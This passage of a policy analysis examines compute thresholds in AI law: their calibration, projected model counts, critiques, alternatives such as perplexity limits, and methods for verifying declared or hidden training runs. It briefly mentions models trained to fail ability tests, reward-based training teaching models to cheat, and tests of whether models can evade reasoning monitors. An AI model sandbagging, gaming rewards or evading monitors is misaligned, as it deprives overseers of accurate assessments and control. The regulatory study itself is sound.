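Officials can inspect a developer's preparations only if the law covers the training run. In most of the laws and proposals described so far, coverage depends on how much compute the run uses. A developer whose run stays just below the threshold doesn't have to give notice or get a licence, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### Why lawmakers count compute

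Lawmakers want a measure that developers know before the run, that rises with a model's abilities, and that exempts small companies. Compute roughly meets all three criteria, the last because it tracks cost. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, the computation cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run.

They add that compute is hard to game. A developer can train a model to fail a test for an ability it still has, but a developer that cuts compute and changes nothing else gets a weaker model.

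Heim and Koessler compare the compute threshold to a step in the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments. The agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a thorough assessment only if it does. In their scheme, a developer above the threshold notifies the state, tests the model and takes some precautions, such as strong security. The test results then determine which safeguards the developer must add and which it may drop.

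An example shows why they want only light duties at this stage. Suppose 50 runs a year exceed the threshold and two of them are dangerous. If a notice costs $500,000, the developers of the 48 harmless runs pay $24 million in total. If a licence costs $500 million more per run, the invented figure used earlier, they pay an extra $24 billion. A legislature might accept the cost of notices to learn about the two dangerous runs, but want a more accurate way to identify such runs before it required licences.

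A licence would also give developers more reason to stay below the threshold than a notification rule would. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP might redesign it to avoid months of review, but would hardly do so to avoid filing a form. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient a year, the company could instead wait about a month and get the same capability from 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as natural progress, not circumvention, but a regulator might still find many runs just under the threshold.

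### 10^25 or 10^26

In 2024 a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covered no model whose developer had officially reported its compute. It was meant for future models whose abilities nobody could predict. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered GPT-4 and its closest rivals. Heim and Koessler thought regulators might set the threshold about ten times lower than models' current abilities warranted, in case better post-training later made existing models more dangerous.

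By late 2026, some of the most capable models had been trained with less compute than the American threshold. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with much less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

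California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26, so these models are not frontier models under their laws. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it is still a frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. But it must publish a report on release only for frontier models, so it could release the others without one.

McCandlish also said that the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. That is hard to check, since OpenAI's models caused the incident and Anthropic does not have OpenAI's training figures.

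Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, a change it expects to affect its own models more than most companies'. Its figures are unaudited, and as a listed company it benefits from looking efficient, but the figures support a rule that would cover more of its own models.

Neither threshold would catch most specialised biological models. Heim and Koessler estimated that AI tools for tasks such as predicting protein structures need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do. Executive Order 14110 therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure this made sense, because data quality matters more for such tools and many organisations can afford a run that small.

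### How many models each threshold covers

The best public count, by the research institute Epoch AI, includes 33 models from 12 companies with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the total is now higher. Epoch put only two models above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, though it calls the Claude figure speculative. It also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but that could be above it.

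Epoch took only one figure, for Inflection-2, directly from a developer's announcement. For some models it multiplied parameters by data or worked from the number of chips and the length of the run. For others it inferred the compute from test scores. When it tested this last method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so an error of that size would put the true figure anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether GPT-4.5 exceeded the American threshold.

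Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch first projected the compute of each year's largest run from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, and counted how many would exceed the threshold. Of its three scenarios, the median extends past trends to 2030, including a 4.6-fold yearly increase in the largest run, and the other two represent plausible extremes.

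| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The history of the lower threshold makes the median scenario plausible. By mid-2025, a little over two years after the release of GPT-4, Epoch's list had 33 models above 10^25. In the median scenario, about 30 models exceed 10^26 within two years of Grok-3, the first model Epoch placed above that level. The EU threshold of 10^25 would cover at least 235 models by 2030 in the same scenario, since every model above 10^26 is also above 10^25.

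The projection leaves out unreleased models and counts each pre-trained model only once, however many versions the developer makes from it. A law that covered internal models or counted each version separately would count more models. McCandlish's disclosure suggests the number could also be lower than projected. If other developers have also improved their models without larger runs, fewer than 30 models may have passed 10^26, but most companies keep their compute secret.

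The growth matters more to a licensing agency than the exact count. An increase from 30 models to 235 in three years is an average of 68 new models a year. If each application takes ten specialists three months, as assumed earlier, the agency would need 170 full-time reviewers to handle 68 applications a year, compared with 50 to handle 20. Epoch concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

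### How a fixed threshold ages

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. As computation gets cheaper, more companies can afford training runs above the threshold. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a run below the threshold can later produce a model as capable as one that once required a run above it.

The table follows an ability that initially requires a 10^26 FLOP training run costing $70 million. It assumes that the number of operations chips deliver per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, a rate that Heim and Koessler cite.

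| Years later | Algorithms 3 times more efficient a year | Cost | Algorithms 6 times more efficient a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $17 million | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $8.4 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $4 million | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1 million | 4.6 × 10^23 | $120,000 |

A 10^26 threshold almost immediately stops catching training runs that produce this ability. A 10^25 threshold keeps catching them for about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

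Researchers disagree about which rate is more accurate. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that measured it. One, by Ho and colleagues (2024), studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly 3 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over two years, the required compute would fall to about a third at the low end of that range and a twenty-eighth at the high end. Progress may also be faster now than in that period. McCandlish expects it to accelerate as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms.

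Because of these trends, a regulator would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering models of the same ability, but raise it to keep the number of covered companies small. Lowering it would bring in start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might have to fall, because society may also adapt. For example, once software companies have fixed the flaws that a certain kind of model can find, another model with the same ability is less dangerous.

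Leading developers normally use better algorithms to build stronger models rather than to rebuild last year's with less compute, so a fixed threshold can keep covering them. It can still miss companies that reproduce the leaders' earlier results with runs below it. This gap is tolerable if notification is meant to warn officials about new abilities, but it defeats the purpose of a law meant to control a known dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen.

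### The critics' evidence

Sara Hooker made an early academic case against compute thresholds in 2024. Heim and Koessler summarise her as doubting that compute tracks risk and warning that any threshold may soon be obsolete. They partly concede the first point but think she overlooks the limited role of a threshold as a first filter. Their answer supports notification better than licensing, because an unnecessary notification imposes so little burden.

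Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, noted that medium-sized models were catching up with large ones. It cites Google's statement that Gemini 1.5 Pro performed at a "broadly similar level" to the earlier and larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus on several tests.

Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.5 Pro took about a third as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than twice as much as Claude 3 Opus. A model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train if the developer uses more data. Epoch puts all four models between 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations. These estimates are rough, and some are inferred from test scores, so they are weak evidence about efficiency.

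By 2025 critics were arguing more broadly that progress no longer came mainly from larger pre-training runs. Epoch concluded that year that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the better model. Companies were getting more from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on 4 December 2026 that show how much this can add. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capabilities index.

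| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, so pre-training explains very little of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3. Heim and Koessler had expected that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of larger runs. They also recommended counting only pre-training compute, which made sense when the rest was about 1 percent of the total. A law that followed this advice now could miss a large part of the compute used to train a model. The EU and California also count later training, so enough reinforcement learning can take a model over their thresholds.

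Distillation is harder to deal with, because a developer can train a large model and use its outputs to teach a smaller one, which acquires much of the large model's ability with less computation. Understanding AI repeats a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had done something similar, using an unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei denied this in a statement that Epoch quotes, saying that Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". A notice rule that covered unreleased models would at least alert officials to the large model, but they might still not learn of a small model that another company trained on its outputs.

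Training compute also leaves out the computation a model performs while answering. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, and usually does better on hard problems when it can write more of them. A user can therefore get better answers from a model without a new training run. For this reason, Epoch did not try to infer the training compute of o1 and o3 from their test scores. A threshold on training compute cannot reflect this effect, though officials can allow for it when they test a model.

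The argument that larger pre-training runs had stopped mattering looks weaker after 2026. Based on the losses OpenAI published in November, Zvi sees rapid improvement in pre-training from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but does not say how much each contributed. Better research can reduce the loss without a larger run, so renewed progress in pre-training does not by itself justify a compute threshold.

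The critics are right that compute is a poor measure of danger, but a compute threshold still has some value as a first filter if nearly all the models that matter lie above it. Anthropic's disclosure is good evidence that a threshold of 10^26 no longer meets that condition. It is less certain whether 10^25 does, because McCandlish did not disclose how far below 10^26 the smaller runs were.

### Other ways to choose who is covered

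A law can combine a compute threshold with a test of the company's size. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models only if it has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The research budget test covers a well-funded laboratory even if it sells nothing. A financial test lets a legislature lower the compute threshold to 10^25 without catching universities and small businesses.

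The law does not cover a new company that has raised, say, $600 million but has no customers, even though it could easily afford one or several 10^25 FLOP training runs. One remedy is to require notice from everyone above the compute threshold and keep the expensive duties for large companies.

Tests of a model's abilities come closer to measuring danger, but a developer cannot use them to find out before the run whether it needs permission. Heim and Koessler point out that a small change in a question's wording can change the result considerably, and that testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. A company might also choose convenient tests or train its model to do badly. Tests are therefore better suited to deciding what a developer must do once the compute threshold has brought its model to the regulator's attention.

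Some developers use a measure called effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms. If a developer's methods are 9 times as efficient as the reference methods, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10^26. This adjustment would keep thresholds from becoming outdated as algorithms improve, but only if everyone agreed on the efficiency factor. That factor depends on which test the developer uses to compare the methods and on confidential details of its algorithms. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now.

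The state can also designate models one by one. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can consider a model's size, data, abilities and number of users, and it presumes a wide reach at 10,000 registered business users. An agency with this power could cover a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below a compute threshold. But a model has no users before release, and officials cannot designate a training run that nobody has told them about. Designation therefore works best alongside a low compute threshold for notification.

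### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, as a common measure for the industry. OpenAI's published version of the proposal calls for developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to exceed it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

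Unlike a compute threshold, a limit of this kind would not become outdated as algorithms improve. A better algorithm lowers a model's loss, so an efficient run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could reach the limit while staying below 10^26. Zvi quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity much better than compute for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right metric.

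Companies can already compare scores in some cases. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own test data, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. When they do not, the loss per token misleads, since a longer token is harder to predict. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests converting to bits per byte of text:

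bits per byte = loss / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.8 with tokens averaging 4 bytes, and another has a loss of 0.9 with tokens averaging 5 bytes. The first scores 0.29 bits per byte and the second 0.26, so the second model predicts better despite its higher loss.

The strongest objection comes from Kaplan's table, where a limit at a loss of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on ability. IT之家 reports that he also worries that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He thinks developers could also manipulate the measure, for example by leaving most computer code out of pre-training and adding it later. This would worsen the model's score on OpenAI's code without much effect on the finished product.

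Another weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. As models approach that minimum, smaller drops in loss will bring larger gains in ability, so later limits would have to be closer together. Zvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the steep recent fall in OpenAI's losses may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits it had little test data.

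Kaplan would use several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research. Together, they would give a fuller picture, but most are available only once a model exists.

| Measure | Available before training | Catches efficient runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | No | Goes out of date as algorithms improve |
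| Revenue or research spending | Yes | Yes, at large companies | Misses new companies |
| Tested abilities | No | Yes | Tests overlook abilities |
| Designation by an agency | Only if the agency knows about the run | Yes | Depends on officials' judgement |
| Perplexity | As a forecast | Yes | Leaves out post-training; no common test data |

Perplexity would be most useful alongside a compute threshold. A notice could state the planned compute, which determines whether the developer must file, and the predicted loss, which officials would use to decide which filings to read first.

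### How the law can change a threshold

If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, a compute threshold that a legislature revises every four years will be 81 times too high just before each revision, compared with 3 times too high if it is revised yearly. Most proposals therefore let an agency change the threshold.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. The Commission must consider better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler think the reference to hardware may rest on a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips increase the number of companies that can pass the threshold but do not make a 10^25 FLOP model more dangerous. They would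 add considerations that the Act leaves out, such as how well society has adapted and better knowledge of which models are risky.

Executive Order 14110 told the secretary of commerce to update its thresholds regularly, and Heim and Koessler advised a review at least every couple of months. California left updates to its legislature. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. Its first recommendations are due within weeks of Anthropic's disclosure.

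As with the Sanders–Casar bill, an agency that can change the compute threshold could widen or narrow the law's reach almost at will. A statute can limit this discretion by setting a range for the threshold, such as 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and by applying each change only to training runs that begin several months later.

A legislature could instead set the threshold by formula, for example at a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model, as Heim and Koessler suggest. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates, that threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok-3's training compute, and five other models on Epoch's list would have exceeded it. In Epoch's median scenario for 2030, about 11 notable models a year would use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, few enough for a licensing agency to examine each one.

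The formula would need a reliable figure for the largest run, which developers usually keep secret, so the state would have to collect the data and publish the threshold. The threshold would also rise with the largest run. If one of Anthropic's rivals trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would move to 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would again fall below it.

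## How training compute is counted, reported and checked

Officials who apply a compute threshold mostly rely on developers' own calculations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check reported figures or detect unreported runs.

### Counting from the hardware

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D starts from the model. The other common method starts from the chips:

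C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure in FLOP/s, utilisation is the share of that speed the chips actually achieve, and time is in seconds. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, at 40 percent of peak:

C = 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer knows how many chips it has and how long they ran, so most of the uncertainty is in utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum computing speed that the training run achieves. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate utilisation at 20 to 60 percent for language models in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Chips lose time waiting for data and for earlier calculations to finish.

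| Utilisation | 100,000 chips for 90 days | 30,000 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| 60% | 4.7 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The larger run exceeds 10^26 FLOP at any normal utilisation rate. The smaller one crosses that threshold at a rate between 40 and 45 percent, so a small error in the rate can change whether the model counts as covered by the American state laws. The developer can only forecast the rate before a run. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a group of language models, reports compute using the EU's version of this formula. The models' developer estimated the large model's utilisation from measurements on the small one.

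A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The European Commission (2025) counts every operation the same at any precision. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers but calculated its compute from the 16-bit speed would therefore report about half the true total.

### Why the two methods disagree

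Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The smaller calculations that 6 × N × D ignores usually explain little of this difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. The hardware method counts everything the chips did, which may include other jobs running on the same machines.

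EU law allows providers to submit just one estimate. Erben and colleagues propose requiring both and taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one method gave 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, the mean would be about 9.5 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold.

Comparing the two estimates of training compute is a useful check only if they are independent. Engineers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6 × N, where N is the number of parameters, and dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. If the developer puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the peak speeds cancel and the result is again 6 × N × D, where D is the number of training tokens. The two estimates then match even if the developer has misstated N. A regulator that wants an independent check should ask for utilisation from the machines' logs.

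### What belongs in the total

In 2024, Heim and Koessler could not identify a standard way to measure training compute. The Commission's guidelines now provide one for the EU. Their general rule is that a provider counts all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

| Computation | Counted in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other post-training | Yes |
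| Generating training data that is not public | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Generating training data that is public | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Safety tests and red-teaming | No |
| Training a separate reward model, or the larger model used in distillation | No |
| Training behind existing weights that the developer builds into its model | Yes |

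The rule on generated (synthetic) data can change a total considerably. Producing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, then trains the same model on the best 1 trillion. Generating the data takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the training takes 2.4 × 10^24. A rule that excluded generation would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute in this step.

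Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer can reuse, because such data can help train many models and it is hard to tell which model produced it. They concede that the AI Act mentions synthetic data generation among the activities to count. They would include the compute used to generate data for one model during its own training, as in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each practice move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Today's reward-based training also has models generate answers and learn from them, so counting only the learning could give a total that is far too low.

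It is unclear whether developers must count the computation used to run a reward model, which scores another model's answers. The guidelines exempt training a reward model but do not expressly exempt running it. *Thomson*'s developer included the 32 chips that scored answers during each stage of reward-based training. The guidelines also exempt the larger model in distillation, so a small model's official total can leave out most of the computation behind its abilities.

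An abandoned run counts only if the final model uses something from it. If a developer abandons a run after 8 × 10^24 FLOP and starts again with new weights, it counts only the second run. If it continues from a saved copy, it has to add the compute used to produce that copy.

The same reasoning applies to a model built on another company's weights. A developer that starts from a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24 has a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The guidelines also include a rule of thumb that someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 1.2 × 10^25. Several companies could each make a smaller change in turn without any of them exceeding the threshold.

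The EU counts training compute per model, so when a run is spread over several sites, the developer adds up the chips at all of them. This is difficult in practice because each site's operator sees only its own part of the run.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider honestly judges it accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Providers must keep records of how they made their estimates, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes.

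### Cloud companies, data centres and chip sellers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already bill by the chip-hour and so can estimate a customer's total compute without seeing any code or data. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that US cloud companies check their largest customers much as banks check theirs.

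A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40 percent utilisation, performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A cloud company that didn't know the utilisation could assume 100 percent and start its checks at 28 million chip-hours.

Under the proposal, the company would verify a customer's identity, directors and ultimate owners before the customer reached the threshold, and ask what the computing was for. It would keep records, watch for unexpected increases, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile to the Department of Commerce. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of about the compute used for GPT-4, which would have affected only a handful of customers at the time.

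Compute reporting rules may have little effect unless regulators enforce them. US banks mostly ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, while regulators did not enforce them, and reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Some customers also began splitting large transactions to stay below the reporting limit, and a developer could likewise divide its computing among several suppliers.

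Cloud reporting works best for developers that rent from an independent company. Google trains on its own machines, so requiring cloud companies to report would not add an independent check on Google unless the rule also required an outside audit. Egan and Heim left open whether the scheme should also cover companies that use their own chips.

Data-centre operators could report the hardware they own instead of how they use it, as the 2024 Commerce proposal would have required for the largest clusters. Chip sellers could report large sales. Erben and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of report to map who has enough chips for a run above the threshold. Some of this information is already public; Meta, for example, announced that it was buying 350,000 H100 chips.

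Recent American measures have focused on foreign customers. Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to identify foreigners who trained powerful models on their machines, a requirement that ended with the order. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location, and exporters to report diverted chips. The Remote Access Security Act, as passed by the House in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled chips over the internet. Neither bill is designed to give officials the size of an American developer's training run. California, New York and Illinois place their reporting duties on developers, not on their suppliers.

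About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives officials any access to cloud companies' records. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for usage data and submit it as proof.

### Checking a declared figure

Erben and colleagues distinguish checking whether a developer has reported a run accurately from finding a run that nobody reported. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same distinction, because a rule holds for all large runs only if the declared ones comply and there are no undeclared ones.

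For a declared run, officials can start by comparing the developer's two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. That is very lenient, because the EU and US thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods normally agree to within a factor of two, so officials could reasonably ask for an explanation of a much smaller mismatch.

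Electricity provides another check on declared compute, and the AI Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy use. If each chip in the 100,000-chip example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the run would use about 300 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. A developer that declared only 10^26 FLOP would have to explain why it had used enough electricity for a run three times as large.

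These comparisons can reveal mistakes and careless understatement, but a developer could supply false documents that agree with one another. Cloud records are harder to falsify because they come from a separate company, but they give only an upper limit on the compute used for training, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. A more direct check is to repeat part of the declared run in a data centre that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls partial re-running. Employees can also report that a figure is false, and EU law protects those who do.

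A rule needs more checking when developers gain more by understating their compute. A developer that does so avoids little more than a form under a notice rule, but under a licensing rule it might avoid the whole extra cost of approval, which was $500 million per run in the invented example used earlier. A licensing regime therefore needs better verification than a notice rule with the same threshold.

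### Finding an undeclared run

Officials looking for an undeclared run can start with the few companies that own or rent enough chips. They can also estimate a model's training compute from its performance, and ask the developer for its records if the estimate is well above the reported figure or if nothing was reported. Better algorithms can also make a model perform unusually well, so a high estimate doesn't prove that the developer broke the rules.

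Another approach is to account for a data centre's whole capacity. In 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If the operator can show that 190 million went to serving customers, 26 million remain. Even at peak speed, the chips could perform only 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP in those remaining hours, so the site alone could not have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. The operator does not have to explain every hour, but somebody must check the records for the 190 million.

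Electrical measurements might help with checks, because training draws power in a recognisable pattern. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings.

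So far, results on detecting AI training from a whole data centre's power use come from simulation. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave an error rate for this kind of detection. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported that its method detected at least 96 percent of simulated training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

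Even a 1 percent false-positive rate produces many false alarms when hidden runs are rare. Suppose officials take 1,000 readings and two come from undeclared runs. The method will probably detect both, but it will also flag about ten of the other readings, so about five in six flags will be wrong. Officials could use a flag to justify a request for records, but not a penalty.

Some verification methods need a genuine sample of permitted work for comparison. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that measures the current flowing to a chip. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson warns that if the sample is corrupt, the monitor can miss training without any sign of a problem.

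A training run spread over several suppliers is harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an argument by Seferis and Fist that such a run is still detectable if each supplier can tell training from other work. Someone would then have to combine the suppliers' reports, because each supplier's part of the run might be too small to attract attention.

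The most ambitious proposals would build the meter into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that could prove that a developer had stayed within a FLOP threshold, without revealing what the developer had trained. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are designed for finding faults, and Ansari considers them too easy to tamper with. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop secure meters and another 4 years to get them into enough data centres. If chip makers had begun in December 2026, the meters would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034.

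### What each check reveals

A developer may accept a check on its training compute total but object to revealing how it builds its models. Methods of checking the total differ greatly in how much they reveal.

| Method | Main use | Readiness | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from parameters and tokens | Declared runs | Works today | Size of the model and its training data |
| Estimate from hardware | Declared runs | Works today | Number of chips, duration, utilisation |
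| Cloud billing records | Both | Works today, if the law allows access | Customer's chip-hours |
| Customer checks | Undeclared runs | Possible soon | Customer's owners and stated purpose |
| Register of large clusters | Undeclared runs | Works today | Who owns how many chips |
| Test scores | Both | Works today, roughly | Nothing secret, if the model is public |
| Power measurements | Undeclared runs | Experiments and simulation | When a site is training |
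| Partial re-running | Declared runs | Research | Code and data, unless the trusted site protects them |
| Meters in chips | Both | Research | Possibly only the total |

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method as the main measure for regulators, partly because it reveals less about the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly considers declaring who owns large clusters less sensitive than declaring how the owners use them. A regulator could start with the less revealing figures and ask for the model's size and data only when those figures looked wrong. The Commission has a duty to keep trade secrets confidential, but a rival could still learn a lot from a leak, because the total compute, combined with a model's test scores, would show how efficient its developer's methods were.

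Some cloud companies, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop models, so they compete with some of their customers. They learn little new about a customer from billing checks. But Egan and Heim also want cloud companies to share information, so that they can recognise a customer that has divided a large project among them. Sharing would give a developer's rivals a view of its plans, and competition law may restrict it. The state could avoid both problems by having each company report separately to a public office, which would add up the chip-hours.

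## What a notice rule leaves unregulated

Even an accurate notice covers only a developer's plan for a run, the run's size and perhaps how the developer will protect it. Much of what can go wrong happens later, or at companies that never had to file. A licence to train would leave some of these gaps too, because it also applies to the run and not to everything people do with the model afterwards.

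### Gaps before and during training

A licence misses the same small runs as a notice rule if both use the same compute threshold, and some of the most capable models of 2026 fall below 10^26 FLOP. A rule on release or use can cover those models if it depends on what a model can do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August, proposes a federal law that would initially cover developers that have begun a 10^26 FLOP run and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It calls compute an imperfect proxy and recommends that the regulator eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities. Such a definition would suit a rule on release better than a rule on planned runs.

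Plans also change after the developer files. Suppose a developer gives notice on 1 March of a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and in June adds enough reinforcement learning to bring the total to 2 × 10^26. Unless the law requires an update, officials still have the March figure. Quarterly filings would correct it within about three months. If a licence required approval for major changes to the run, officials would learn of them before they happened.

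Neither a licence nor a notice rule for training runs would cover improvements made without training. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) points out that today's systems get their abilities from the underlying model, compute and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan, use tools and work alongside copies of itself). A developer can rewrite the scaffolding in a week. The letter therefore recommends reviewing developers instead of individual models. A rule on release or use could require new tests after a large change, but officials would have to define which changes count as large.

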